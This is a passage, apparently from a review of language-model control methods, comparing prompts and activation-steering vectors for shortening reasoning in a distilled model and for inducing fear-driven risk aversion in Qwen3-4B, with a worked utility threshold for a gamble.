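| AMC 2023 | −32% | +0.8 | −3% | −7.5 |
| AIME 2024 | −26% | 0.0 | −20% | −3.3 |

Despite its training on long traces, the distilled model followed the request as closely as the instruction-tuned one on easy problems. On harder problems it shortened its reasoning less, and it lost accuracy on all four benchmarks.

Zhuang and colleagues found that adding "use less reflection" to the prompt of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B cut the number of reflection words from 39.1 to 24.3 per response and raised accuracy under the 4,096-token limit from 60.8% to 67.2%. These results are more favourable to prompting than their argument that prompts cannot control reflection well in this model. Steering reduced the number of reflection words further, to about 10.7. A vector built from the difference that the prompt made to the activations had almost no effect, so a prompt can work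 in a distilled model even when a vector derived from it does not. Du and colleagues also derived their length vector from prompts, and it did work, but they applied it at 15 layers, whereas Zhuang and colleagues steered at one.

Prompts can also be too strong. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tried to make Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, choose as a frightened or angry person would. One choice was between a certain $5 and a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. Without steering, the model nearly always took the option with the higher average. With a prompt describing fear, it almost never gambled, and milder wording did not reliably weaken the effect.

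An emotion vector produced more gradual changes. Tak and colleagues described the model's choices by a value x^ρ for a gain of x dollars, where a ρ below 1 means that larger gains count for less than their full amount. The certain $5 becomes more attractive than the gamble when

5^ρ > 0.1 × 100^ρ

which holds for any ρ below about 0.77. Without steering, ρ was close to 1. Strengthening the fear vector lowered it smoothly, though the vector's effects were smaller and less reliable than the prompt's.

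The fear vector affected decisions more with thinking on. With thinking off, it mostly changed the tone of the response on many tasks. The long trace therefore made steering more effective, the reverse of the result for bias in the Llama siblings. In the traces, the model reasoned in a frightened tone, which may explain the larger effect, because that text could then influence the decision. A bias vector that left the written steps unchanged would not affect the answer in this way.
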